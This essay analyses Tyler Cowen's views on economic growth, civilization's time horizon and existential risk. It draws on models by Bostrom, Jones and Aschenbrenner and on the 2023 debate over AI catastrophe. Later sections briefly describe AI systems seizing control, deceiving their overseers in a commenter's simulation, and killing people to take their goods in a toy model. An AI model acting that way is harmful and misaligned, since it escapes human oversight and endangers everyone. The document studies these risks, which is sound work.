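His guess is based on the risk of a major war, which is small in any one year but adds up over time. Patel mentioned Steven Pinker's evidence that violence has declined, and Cowen answered that the same data fit a pattern in which major wars become rarer but each is worse than the last. He asked what will happen when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that free societies will stay ahead of their enemies by out-innovating them. Cowen replied that destroying is much cheaper than building,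 and that the most likely cause of disaster is a mad general or a false alarm, which a lead in innovation does not rule out. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Tyler Cowen*, he said that 700 or 800 years was the best case, and a generous one.

These figures are not very consistent. If the yearly hazard is constant and civilization lasts 750 years on average, it has only about a one in four chance of lasting 1,000 years. Cowen's 10 percent chance of collapse within 1,000 years would imply an average of about 9,500 years. He did say "at least" 10 percent, but he also told Wiblin that his argument would work if the most likely outcome were that everything ends in 10,000 years. His horizon seems to vary by more than a factor of ten, which matters a good deal.

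It would also be longer if civilization could recover from a collapse. When Patel interviewed him again in 2022, Cowen agreed that a nuclear war probably would not kill everyone, but he expected the survivors to live at medieval standards, with small populations and a lot of violence. He saw no reason to think they would recover within 400 years. Humans made hardly any progress for hundreds of thousands of years, and few of the world's many fairly independent regions in 1500 advanced much. He did not rule out recovery, but he said there are no good theories of how it happens.

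Settling space would also help civilization last much longer, since one war could then not destroy everything. Cowen doubts that people will do it on any scale, because distances are vast, nothing travels faster than light, and he sees no economic reason to leave Earth while its oceans and deserts are mostly empty. Wiblin suggested sending self-replicating machines instead. Cowen answered that no alien civilization seems to have sent any here, which makes him more pessimistic. He would still vote to fund space exploration.

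Cowen also has a philosophical objection to relying on space. He told Patel that someone who thinks humanity could settle galaxies will become obsessed with doing so, though not necessarily with safety. The world people now live in will hardly seem to matter to that person. Cowen compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should determine how a person lives. His intuition is that such arguments should not apply, though he admits that "if that's right, it's right".

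Cowen's position depends on this intuition. A 1 percent chance that civilization lasts a million years adds 10,000 years to its expected length, more than ten times his best guess of 800 years. So even if a short future is likely, he needs a reason to give unlikely long futures little weight while still letting a 63 percent chance of progress outweigh a 37 percent chance of decline. He told Wiblin that his own argument might be a new Pascal's wager if the chance of sustained growth is closer to 1 percent, but he didn't say at what point between 1 and 63 percent the reasoning stops working.

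### Bostrom's vast future

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gives future people at least as much weight as Cowen does, but he reaches a different priority because he considers a far larger future. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

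Bostrom takes this as a reason to put safety ahead of speed, although he first presents it as an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could cause or prevent only years or decades of delay. Arriving even a century late would lose a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concludes that utilitarians should treat safety as their first, second, third and fourth priority. He thinks this conclusion survives some discounting of the future and applies to many people who aren't utilitarians.

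The same reasoning justifies much less delay on Cowen's horizon. If civilization has 800 years left, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth roughly 8 years of delay. That is still a lot, but delaying progress by decades to remove a tenth of a point of risk would no longer be worth it.

Bostrom also considers the view that only people who are alive now or will exist anyway matter. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because each living person would lose about 40 years of life, which makes it comparable to world poverty or disease. If people alive today had even a small chance of living long enough to have their lives greatly extended, preventing extinction would matter more, but so would faster technological progress, since many would otherwise die of old age first. They would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying before then. Cowen does not hold this view,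 because he also counts people who do not yet exist.

### How much risk a gain in growth is worth

How much the time horizon matters depends on whether a policy delivers a level gain or a rate gain. The following calculation, which does not come from Cowen or Bostrom, illustrates this. A planner must decide how large a one-time risk of extinction to accept now in exchange for extra growth. If civilization survives that risk, it faces no other hazard until it ends on a fixed date. The calculation uses the same utility function and value of life as Dourado's gamble above, and assumes 2 percent growth, a constant population and no discounting of well-being.

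Over a horizon of 100 years, growth raises the value of a year of life steadily from 6 to 8, measured in years of today's consumption, so the century is worth 100 times 7, or 700. A reform that permanently raises the level of income by 1 percent adds about 0.01 to the value of each year, or 1 in total, so it justifies a risk of about 1 in 700, or 0.14 percent. Over 800 years, the value of a year rises to 22 and the whole future is worth 11,200, while the reform adds only 8. The acceptable risk falls to 0.07 percent, and over 10,000 years it falls to 0.009 percent.

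This is the effect Cowen described, in which a longer future makes people care mostly about safety. But suppose the reform instead permanently raises the growth rate from 2 to 2.1 percent. Its contribution starts at zero and grows every year, totaling 5 over 100 years, 320 over 800 years and 50,000 over 10,000 years. The acceptable risk now rises with the horizon, from 0.7 percent to 2.9 and then 4.7 percent. It approaches but never exceeds 5 percent, because in the very long run nearly all the value comes from growth, and the reform increases growth by a twentieth. A catastrophe would also destroy the extra growth, and allowing for this lowers the 2.9 and 4.7 percent figures to 2.8 and 4.5 percent.

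| Horizon in years | One-off 1 percent rise in income | Growth of 2.1 instead of 2 percent, for good | The same faster growth, if life can become at most twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 800 | 0.07% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.009% | 4.7% | 0.04% |

The larger figures in the third column assume that growth never stops, which is impossible. Ten thousand years of 2 percent growth would multiply consumption by about 10^87, but the observable universe contains only roughly 10^80 atoms. Cowen agreed with Patel that growth on Earth must be finite, but thought it could continue for a long time.

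The last column uses Cowen's guess that life might become twice as good as it is today. Under the assumptions above, that happens when consumption reaches about 400 times today's level, after 300 years at 2 percent growth or 286 years at 2.1 percent. If nothing improves after that, faster growth brings the best possible life forward by 14 years and makes no difference to anyone born later. The total gain is about 43 years of today's consumption, however long civilization lasts. But the value of surviving keeps rising with the horizon, so the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero, as it does for a level gain.

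Cowen's horizon of 700 or 800 years is then close to the longest for which his argument works. Over that period, a lasting increase in growth would still justify a risk of about half a percent, but over 10,000 years it would justify less than a tenth of that risk.

The arguments so far assume that growth increases risk. Cowen has also been drawn to the view that growth lowers the total risk. *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, recommends an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a formal model. In the model, risk first rises as a society develops and then falls, because richer people value their lives more and spend more on protecting them. Faster growth moves society through both phases sooner, which lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. If that is right, the planner in the calculation above faces no trade-off, and slowing growth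 would be more dangerous.

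## 2016 to 2021: the first models linking growth and existential risk

The idea that wealth leads to safety came from research on why people spend more on staying alive as they get richer, not from Cowen, and it predates Aschenbrenner's essay. Jones and the economist Robert Hall had studied that question for health care, and Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) extended the answer to economic growth as a whole. Some technologies, such as vaccines, save lives, and others threaten them. Jones worked out how fast an economy should grow when its technologies affect survival as well as consumption.

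### Russian roulette

Jones's 2013 draft of *Life and Growth* starts with a model that he calls Russian roulette. Each generation consists of one person, who chooses whether to do research. Research normally raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it kills the person. Without research, consumption stays where it is and nobody dies early. To a close approximation, research is worth doing as long as

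g > π/(1 − π) × u(c)/(u′(c)·c)

The last term is the value of life in consumption units, where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar.

The effect of getting richer depends on gamma. In Jones's version with gamma below 1, the value of life stays at a fixed multiple of consumption, so a gamble that is worth taking today remains worth taking as people get richer. If gamma is 1 or higher, the multiple rises with income, and eventually people have so much to lose that they stop doing research.

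"Eventually" could mean decades or centuries. Suppose research adds 2 percent to consumption each year at a 0.1 percent risk of disaster, and a year of life is currently worth six times a year's consumption. (These numbers are an illustration, not Jones's.) Research then stops being worthwhile once a year of life is worth about 20 times a year's consumption. With a gamma of 2, this happens when people are three times as rich as today, after about 55 years. With logarithmic utility, it happens when they are about a million times as rich, after some 700 years. If the disaster were extinction, a society with logarithmic utility would have about an even chance of surviving that long. Jones later built his analysis of AI on the same comparison between growth and the value of life.

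### Buying safety

Research can also make people safer, so Jones's main model has two kinds of goods. Consumption goods make life more pleasant, and life-saving goods, such as medicines, seatbelts and pollution scrubbers, lower each person's risk of dying. People work either as scientists, who find new ideas, or as workers, who use those ideas to make goods.

If a fixed share of people works on each kind of good, consumption and safety grow at the same rate and mortality falls towards zero. When gamma is high enough, however, society does better to keep moving scientists and workers out of consumption and into saving lives as the value of life rises. Consumption never stops growing, but it may grow at, for example, 1 percent a year when 4 percent is possible.

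GDP growth does not slow in the same way, because GDP also counts life-saving goods. Cowen could therefore accept Jones's result without giving up growth, provided Wealth Plus includes longer and safer lives. He publicized the paper on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Will all of economic growth be absorbed into life extension?* (2016).

Health spending fits the prediction. In a 2013 summary of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Jones reports that it rose from about 5 percent of US GDP in 1960 to more than 17 percent, and that its share is rising in every country with data in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to The Incidental Economist's *The revealed preference for health care*, he also shows that health takes a growing share of American and OECD spending on research and development. Hall and Jones had earlier projected that the best health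 share for the United States would probably exceed 30 percent of spending by the middle of this century.

These figures are much weaker evidence about existential risk. Health spending also rises because populations age and insurers pay the bills. More importantly, a household can't buy its own protection from nuclear war the way it can buy better medical care as it gets richer.

### A model in which consumption creates risk

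In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a post on his blog For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner calls safety a luxury good, meaning that people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) applied this idea to dangers that threaten everyone at once. He wrote the draft as a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supervised by the economist Philip Trammell.

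Cowen praised the draft that September in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth*, where he repeated a rumour that Aschenbrenner was about 17 and asked readers who knew him to put them in touch. Cowen does not seem to have funded the paper, whose acknowledgements thank the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute for their support. Cowen's grant programme, Emergent Ventures, did give Aschenbrenner money. However, Marginal Revolution's *Progress Studies tranche of Emergent Ventures* (2019) announced that grant in November, after the draft was public, and described it as support for a summer in the Bay Area and for his career.

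Aschenbrenner kept Jones's division of the population into workers and scientists, and replaced life-saving goods with safety goods, which include arms treaties, laboratory protections and pollution control. He changed the source of the danger in two ways. In Jones's main model, nothing people consume raises their risk of dying. In Aschenbrenner's, consumption itself is dangerous, because more of it can mean more carbon emissions, more powerful AI and more hazardous biotechnology. Risk also depends on totals instead of amounts per person, since the climate responds to all the carbon that people emit. The hazard rate in year t is

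δₜ = δ̄ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

Here C is total consumption, H is total output of safety goods, and δ̄ is a constant. Epsilon (ε) measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and beta (β) measures how strongly safety goods reduce it. In his main simulation, epsilon is 0.4 and beta is 0.3. Doubling consumption alone raises the hazard by 32 percent, and society needs about 2.5 times as many safety goods to offset this. Doubling both raises the hazard by 7 percent. Aschenbrenner calls this the scale effect of existential risk. If epsilon were smaller than beta, a larger economy with the same share of safety goods would be safer.

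A single representative person decides how many people do each job. Aschenbrenner has this person discount future well-being mainly to study what happens when the public cares little about the distant future. After a catastrophe, utility is zero forever. Long-run survival is possible only if the yearly risks add up to a finite sum.

### When catastrophe is certain

Long-run growth in the model comes from population growth, because keeping ideas growing at a steady rate requires ever more scientists. Each percentage point of population growth eventually adds R points to the growth of output per worker in the safety sector, where R summarizes how productive research is. Aschenbrenner cites 0.5 to 2 as a plausible range for R. His results depend on R, on gamma, and on how epsilon compares with beta.

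| Relative strength of consumption and safety | Fixed share of people in safety | Best allocation, gamma above 1 | Best allocation, gamma 1 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon below beta | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible |
| Epsilon moderately above beta | Hazard grows without limit, catastrophe certain | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard settles at a positive level, catastrophe certain |
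| Epsilon above beta × (1 + R) | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

When epsilon is moderately above beta, the outcome depends on whether people shift towards safety as they get richer. If gamma is above 1, they value life more as their wealth grows, and they move into safety work fast enough to outweigh the scale effect, so society can survive. The share of people making consumption goods falls towards zero, but consumption still grows because better technology more than offsets the loss of workers. With the epsilon and beta above, a gamma of 1.5 and R between 0.5 and 2, Aschenbrenner's formula gives long-run consumption growth of only 11 to 28 percent of the feasible rate.

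When epsilon is far above beta, no acceptable policy prevents catastrophe. Even if almost everyone works on safety, population growth enlarges the dangerous economy faster than research improves safety. Halting population growth doesn't help, because safety technology then stops improving and the hazard stays high. The remaining option is to keep cutting consumption, which would eventually make life worse than death.

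Aschenbrenner has little evidence about which case describes the real world. World output and the danger from technology have both grown greatly in a century, while efforts to reduce the danger have grown from almost nothing. Under his formula, if safety's share of output stays constant, risk can rise only if epsilon exceeds beta. But he found no good data on safety spending, and his evidence that risk has risen includes the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets by judgement. Most estimates of gamma are above 1, which favours survival.

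He calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible". If R is 0.5, the threshold for epsilon is only one and a half times beta. With a beta of 0.3, raising epsilon from 0.4 to 0.46 would make catastrophe certain, and nobody can measure either number that precisely. The abstract of *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020), a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, no longer mentions this case.

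Aschenbrenner concentrates on the middle case partly because no policy can change the long-run outcome if catastrophe is certain. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, his forum post announcing the draft, asked whether this neglects worlds in which humanity eventually dies out, but only after tens of millions of years, where extending its life would still be valuable. Aschenbrenner answered that worlds with lasting survival are dramatically more valuable, but agreed that the question deserved more thought. The question matters even more to someone like Cowen, who expects civilization to end within centuries and cares what happens before then.

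### The risk Kuznets curve

Aschenbrenner simulated the middle case with the values above, discounting well-being at 2 percent a year. He chose the remaining numbers so that one year in the simulation resembles the present, with a hazard of 0.1 percent, consumption per person growing about 1 percent a year, and 95 percent of workers making consumption goods.

In the simulation, the hazard starts low and rises as the economy grows. People move into safety work as they get richer, workers before scientists, but the scale effect outweighs this for a long time. Eventually safety grows fast enough to bring the hazard down. Aschenbrenner calls this pattern the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution first rises with development and then falls. His curve formalizes the idea, which he takes from Carl Sagan and Parfit, that humanity is passing through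 a "time of perils", rich enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing this.

In the simulation, civilization has a 19.3 percent chance of long-run survival from today. The yearly risks therefore add up to about 1.65, the same total as 1,645 years at today's hazard. Aschenbrenner stresses that his parameters are illustrative and that a different starting hazard would change the result.

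He then raised population growth from 1 to 2 percent for 30 years, as a stand-in for anything that speeds up growth for a while and leaves the economy permanently larger. The hazard rises faster at first, but people also get richer sooner, so they shift toward safety sooner and the hazard starts falling earlier. The probability of long-run survival rises to 20.8 percent, equivalent to removing about 75 years of risk at today's level. According to the model, someone looking only at the first few hundred years of data would wrongly conclude that faster growth had made the world more dangerous, which makes the prediction nearly impossible to test.

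A boom that reverses, by contrast, lowers the chance of survival. If population grows 2 percent a year for 40 years and then not at all for 40 years, the economy returns to its old path. People end up no richer in the long run, but the extra production in the meantime adds risk and reduces the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points. The model therefore supports lasting increases in income, as Cowen does, but not a short-lived stimulus.

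Stagnation is dangerous in the model because it leaves society near the top of the curve. A society that stopped growing today would face a 0.1 percent hazard every year and would certainly be destroyed eventually. But a growing society faces higher yearly risks for centuries, so at first the stagnant society is more likely to survive. The growing society must have the better chance of survival within 1,645 years, since the stagnant society's chance has by then dropped to 19.3 percent. That change probably comes only after the 700 or 800 years that Cowen expects civilization to last, so a person with his horizon who cared only about survival might prefer stagnation.

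Aschenbrenner also compared wealth with patience as ways to make people care about safety. If gamma is 2, doubling consumption raises the demand for safety about as much as cutting the discount rate on well-being from 2 percent to 1 percent. If gamma is 1.1, doubling consumption has only the effect of a cut from 2 percent to 1.87 percent. Persuading people to care about the future could therefore be much easier than making them rich enough to demand the same level of safety. In the model, direct spending on safety is also very valuable during the time of perils, because so few people work on safety then, but he did not compare it with faster growth.

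### Objections to the model

Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts summarized and critiqued the 2019 draft, with advice from Trammell. Neither has a background in economics. They think the model should shift people's views only slightly, because equally reasonable assumptions can reverse many of its conclusions.

Several common objections do not trouble them. They doubt that the important results would change if the model included capital, or if its people had descendants instead of living forever. They accept that nearly everyone might one day work on safety, perhaps monitoring dangerous goods. They also do not think risk must depend on how fast production grows. Society could spend ten times as much on electricity without raising risk if most of the money went to carbon capture. This reply works for emissions but is less convincing for technologies whose first use could be disastrous.

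Snodin and Holness-Tofts think the hazard formula is the weakest part of the model. It treats epsilon and beta as constants, but in reality they would depend on which technologies people invent, in what order, and how well institutions work. Safety technology might be weak now and powerful later, in which case an economist who measured today's exponents would wrongly conclude that humanity was doomed. Society could also switch to safer kinds of consumption, for instance by banning some technologies and moving spending from luxuries to carbon capture. The model's conclusion that catastrophe is certain when epsilon is high may therefore come from the formula and not hold in reality.

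The gloomiest result may also depend on how the model generates growth. Trammell provisionally found that in a version with a fixed population and productivity that grows on its own, catastrophe is not certain at high epsilon, provided gamma is not too small. Since forecasters expect population growth to slow sharply over the next century, this finding is a serious reason not to rely on that result.

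The existential risk researcher Carl Shulman objected that Aschenbrenner assumes away nearly all of the problem by letting one decision-maker choose for the world. Such a decision-maker would have no nuclear arsenals and would have stopped COVID-19 early. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear each other, and they may keep doing so however rich they become. Someone replied that neglecting future generations matters more than failing to cooperate across countries, because caring about foreigners might multiply America's willingness to pay for safety by ten, while caring fully about the future would multiply it far more. Shulman answered that caring about the future can also make rivalry worse, since it raises the value of controlling that future. Snodin agreed that he had said little about this in his critique, and suggested that epsilon could include spending on dangerous weapons.

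Aschenbrenner had partly anticipated the objection. He wrote that the curve is not a prediction about any actual country, and that the best allocation is a rough guide to what future institutions will aim at. This second assumption is a weak point in his case for faster growth, which requires rich societies to buy the safety they want. If their institutions fail to do so, extra growth brings the extra risk without the earlier turn towards safety.

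Another dispute concerns how much stopping growth would reduce existential risk. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post argued that most of the danger comes from technologies not yet invented. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of a human-made existential catastrophe this century at about 19 percent, and the commenter guessed that halting growth would cut it to between 0.3 and 4 percent. Someone pointed out in reply that Ord's figure mostly reflects technologies he expects later in the century. If today's risk is 1 percent a century, most of it probably comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, and stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent.

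That reply shows that stagnation would carry some risk, but the risk looks fairly low on its numbers. A stagnant civilization would last 12,500 years on average at a risk of 0.8 percent a century, but only 1,000 years at the risk level in Aschenbrenner's simulation. The strength of his case against stagnation depends heavily on how much risk existing technology carries and how much more new inventions would add.

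Snodin and Holness-Tofts consider a few conclusions robust. Richer people have reason to spend more on protecting their future, and a time of perils can arise from simple assumptions, without many claims about particular technologies. They also endorse an argument for speeding up growth if growth is inevitable and its effect on risk never changes direction. If growth always raises risk, humanity is doomed anyway, so only the worlds in which growth lowers risk matter to the decision. But this argument doesn't apply to the Kuznets curve, where growth first raises risk and then lowers it, and even a doomed civilization loses something if it ends sooner.

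In the model, the benefits of faster growth also arrive over centuries, and AI may not allow that much time. One commenter noted that if AI settles humanity's fate within 50 to 100 years, faster growth would bring the extra risk but not the later gains in safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that slower growth is better because additional researchers and computing power help dangerous AI more than safe AI. Snodin and Holness-Tofts concede that if he is right, people can probably learn little about AI from the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner later rebuilt it on more general assumptions and still found that some technological growth is usually safer than none, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025).

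## 2022 to 2026: Cowen's answer to AI catastrophe risk

Cowen had praised Aschenbrenner's model in 2019, but when people began asking him about catastrophe from AI, he used other arguments. He set them out in a talk at the University of St Andrews in December 2022, in an essay in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, and two months later on EconTalk, a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts. He wants society to go ahead with AI for two independent sets of reasons, one about how likely a catastrophe is and the other about whether anyone could stop AI.

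### The magic wand

In his St Andrews talk on effective altruism, Cowen complained that the movement worried about the wrong catastrophe. He considers nuclear war, or war with future weapons, a greater danger than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. He said he was at least 50 times as worried about nuclear war as some effective altruists he knew who worried most about AGI. He added that the survivors of such a war would be too poor to deal with other threats, such as an asteroid.

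Cowen conceded that he could see the case for stopping all progress in AI if someone could do it with a magic wand. But he argued that no one can, because the United Nations is powerless and several countries are building AI. The practical question is whether the United States or China comes first. Cowen wants the United States to win, partly out of loyalty and partly because he thinks it would be better for the world, so he favours going "full steam ahead".

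He was also pessimistic about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thought that aligning 97 percent of systems would be a phenomenal result, but that if AI is powerful enough to destroy everything, the other 3 percent could still do it. He suspected that alignment researchers had made AI riskier on balance by getting everyone to think about the terrible things it might do.

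Cowen offered the 97 percent argument as a reason to expect little from alignment research. If each system has an independent 3 percent chance of being dangerous, there is an even chance that at least one of the first 23 is. But this is a better reason not to build systems that powerful. To avoid that conclusion, he has to believe either that AI will not become so powerful or that nobody can prevent such AI from being built.

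### Radical agnosticism

Cowen (2023) begins with how unusual recent history has been. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and no truly radical technological change. He says AI will bring such change, and events in Ukraine or Taiwan may end American dominance. He compares AI to the printing press, which enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's day really knew what was coming, yet Cowen thinks anyone redoing history would keep the press.

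Cowen concludes that nobody can foresee the medium-term or long-term effects of such a technology. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" in response to predictions of AI doom, treating extinction as a distant possibility, like every other specific scenario. He also thinks that people who keep arguing about AI talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easy to imagine and it is hard to explain in advance how a society will hold together.

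Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy in his title is to reason that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, and considered what it might be.

Cowen might mean that things almost never kill all of humanity, so the estimate should start very low and stay there without strong evidence. Alexander asks what people should think if astronomers spotted an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. There is no track record for such an event, so the estimate depends on what one compares it to. He counts about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed everyone. He also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human-like species arose from an older one, and says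 the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time. The second count is questionable because some of the older species may simply have evolved into the newer ones, but his point holds as long as neither comparison is obviously right.

Alternatively, Cowen might mean that extinction is one future among very many. Someone who lists a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everyone, could conclude that the chance of extinction is 1 percent. But that number depends on how they write the list. Dividing the peaceful visits into finer types lowers it, and dividing the ways of dying raises it. This objection seems decisive, because the real chance of extinction can't depend on how many other outcomes someone names.

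A third possibility is that people should treat an unproven danger as zero. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although there was also no evidence that it didn't.

Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent and complained that Cowen gave no number. Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 33 percent, 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that the median AI researcher believes, according to a survey Alexander cites. But Alexander's rule for ignorance is no better than the reasoning he attacks. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. The aliens in his example could kill humanity, trade with it or ignore it, and these outcomes cannot each have a 50 percent chance because the total would be 150 percent.

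Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog largely about AI, replied at greater length. He agrees with Cowen about almost every earlier technology and considered the direct risks of GPT-4 acceptable, but he disagrees about systems that are more intelligent than people, think faster and can copy themselves. He argues that somebody will give such systems goals, and that controlling the future helps with nearly any ambitious goal, so control will pass from people to the machines unless something goes very right. This forecast does not depend on a specific scenario, just as an actuary can estimate the chance that a 40-year-old will die by 70 without knowing how.

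Cowen's agnosticism is therefore a reason to distrust detailed stories, but it doesn't show that the overall risk is low. It also fits poorly with his 2006 reply to Lenman, where he treated uncertainty about the future as a reason to concentrate on the largest events.

### Stasis, China and cooperation

Cowen argues that the old stability will end with or without AI, so people should ask whether they will at least gain something from the change. He anticipates the objection that no one should board a plane while radically uncertain whether it can land, and replies that staying on the ground is impossible. He says AI could make intelligence widely available, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership. He sees no reason to wait and get "a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem", and no prospect of international cooperation when governments can't revive the World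 Trade Organization or end the war in Ukraine. He still supports alignment work, as he would support improving any technology, and says he has funded some through Emergent Ventures.

Cowen is probably right that nobody can keep the world as it was in 2022, but people can still choose how fast it changes. Mowshowitz says that if everyone had to board some plane eventually, he would work on airplane safety first. He accepted that nobody was going to prevent GPT-5, but still thought it was worth slowing down later, more dangerous systems.

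Cowen's point about other existential risks is sound, but it justifies only a limited amount of added risk from AI. His 2018 estimate that civilization had a 10 percent chance of collapsing within 1,000 years amounts to about 1 percent per century. His guess that it has 700 or 800 years left implies about 12 percent per century. So an AI that removed every other danger for a hundred years would offset an added risk of 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on which figure is right. AI could also increase those dangers. Cowen told Patel in 2024 that big new technologies bring arms races, which bad people sometimes win, and that there was a reasonably high chance of "another crazy period" like seventeenth-century England, with its civil war and executed king.

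The argument about China concerns who builds advanced AI first. If everyone might die, the builder's nationality matters only to the extent that it changes the odds of survival or the kind of world the survivors get. Mowshowitz grants that it might change both. He imagines, without endorsing the numbers, a 50 percent chance that humanity dies if the United States builds AGI quickly and a 75 percent chance if China does. Perhaps Americans should then go ahead, but with heavy hearts and without treating the 50 percent as nearly zero.

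With those numbers, a lot depends on whether an agreement is possible. If a successful attempt would cut the risk to 10 percent and a failed one would give China the lead, trying would be worthwhile if the chance of success were more than about 38 percent. Cowen evidently thinks the chance is far lower, and his examples of failed cooperation are fair. But in 2018 he praised the cooperation that secured loose nuclear weapons after the Soviet collapse, when recent enemies worked together on the most dangerous technology of its time.

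### The request for a model

By May 2023, Cowen was arguing that people who fear AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain, according to the EconTalk episode description he reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*.

*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes Cowen saying on the podcast that he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world is supposed to end. As far as he could tell, nobody had produced one in about 20 years. He contrasted this with COVID and climate change, where anyone can look at the models, decide whether they like them and see how well they fit the data.

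One reader objected that any model would be a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows which paths the technology will take. Cowen himself had held this view two months earlier. If nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do, no model of its effects deserves much belief, and the request for one is impossible to meet. Cowen can reasonably reply that the burden of proof falls on those who claim to foresee more, but if they fail to meet it, the risk remains unknown.

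Testing against data is a separate difficulty. Another commenter imagined someone 10 million years ago trying to show that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee. That person would have had no trend to extrapolate, only a speculative story about apes that might one day invent weapons.

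People did offer models. One commenter built a simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. He sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was cool but not actual evidence. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith into software. Carlsmith had divided the risk into steps that must all happen for a catastrophe to follow, so that its probability can be estimated by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. The result is very sensitive to the estimates. With six steps, raising each estimate from 60 to 80 percent raises the result from about 5 to 26 percent.

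A blogger who had first thought the exercise pointless later tried it with a textbook economic model in which consumers own goods and trade them at market prices. He made one consumer a superintelligent AI that can kill the others and take their goods before trading begins. Trading lets the AI buy only as much as its own goods are worth, while killing everyone gives it all the goods. More goods are never worse in this model, so killing everyone is always among the AI's best choices.

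The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the AI can kill everyone at no cost, and the blogger says that the model does not show whether AI will have that power. His model also leaves out production. A reader pointed out that living people might make things the AI wants, in which case it would have to compare what they own with what they could go on producing. Cowen asked for a mathematical model, and each of these attempts is one. But they all make assumptions about what AI will be able to do and what it will want, which are the matters in dispute.

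### Half a percentage point a year

Cowen has been much more willing to forecast AI's effect on growth. At the Progress Conference in 2024, Patel asked him why AI would not raise growth to 20 percent a year or more. Cowen said he expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which people would hardly notice in any one year but which would transform the world over 30 or 40 years.

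He gives bottlenecks as the main reason. Government, health care, education and nonprofits make up about half of the US economy by his rough count, and he thinks they will take about 30 years to adapt. If that half keeps growing at 2 percent, the other half must grow at 3 percent for the whole economy to grow at 2.5 percent, and at 18 percent for it to grow at 10 percent. Economists also expect the slow half to take a growing share of spending, an effect they call cost disease. When one industry becomes more productive, its wages rise. Barbers must then earn more or they will leave for better jobs, so haircuts become relatively expensive.

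Patel objected that AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many workers. Cowen answered that cost disease is one case of a more general problem, which is that when one input becomes abundant, the others hold the economy back. Most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce. AI might halve the 20 years it takes to develop a drug, but the drug would still go through clinical trials and regulatory review. New energy supplies take years to build, and many people will fight changes to the world they grew up in.

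Patel pointed out that China grew by about 10 percent a year for decades. Cowen replied that China started from around $200 per person and is still a middle-income country. He also rejects the growth model that Jones uses, in which more people produce more ideas and so faster growth. He was not sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate. Rejecting the model is more radical than his forecast requires, and it removes one of the main ways AI could produce very fast growth.

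In a 2026 interview for Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen kept to the figure, expecting US growth of about 2.5 percent instead of 2. He said better software and inventory management raised productivity growth by about half a point in the late 1990s, and that although AI is a far better technology, the pace depends on how quickly people adopt it. He would raise his estimate immediately if inefficient institutions rushed to rebuild themselves around AI, but he considers this highly unlikely. He also thinks growth statistics miss much of the benefit of something entirely new, such as a cure for pancreatic cancer. He expects that within about 40 years medicine will cure basically everything that kills people.

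These are forecasts of a radical technology's long-run effects, and Cowen had said in 2023 that nobody could make such forecasts. He bases them on earlier technologies such as electricity, which is sensible but raises Alexander's question of which comparison to choose. He also told Patel that he trusts AI experts to judge how powerful AI will become, and experts on the spread of technology to judge how long it will take to spread. He evidently does not trust the many AI researchers who take extinction seriously to judge that risk, perhaps because he thinks the fate of societies is outside their field.

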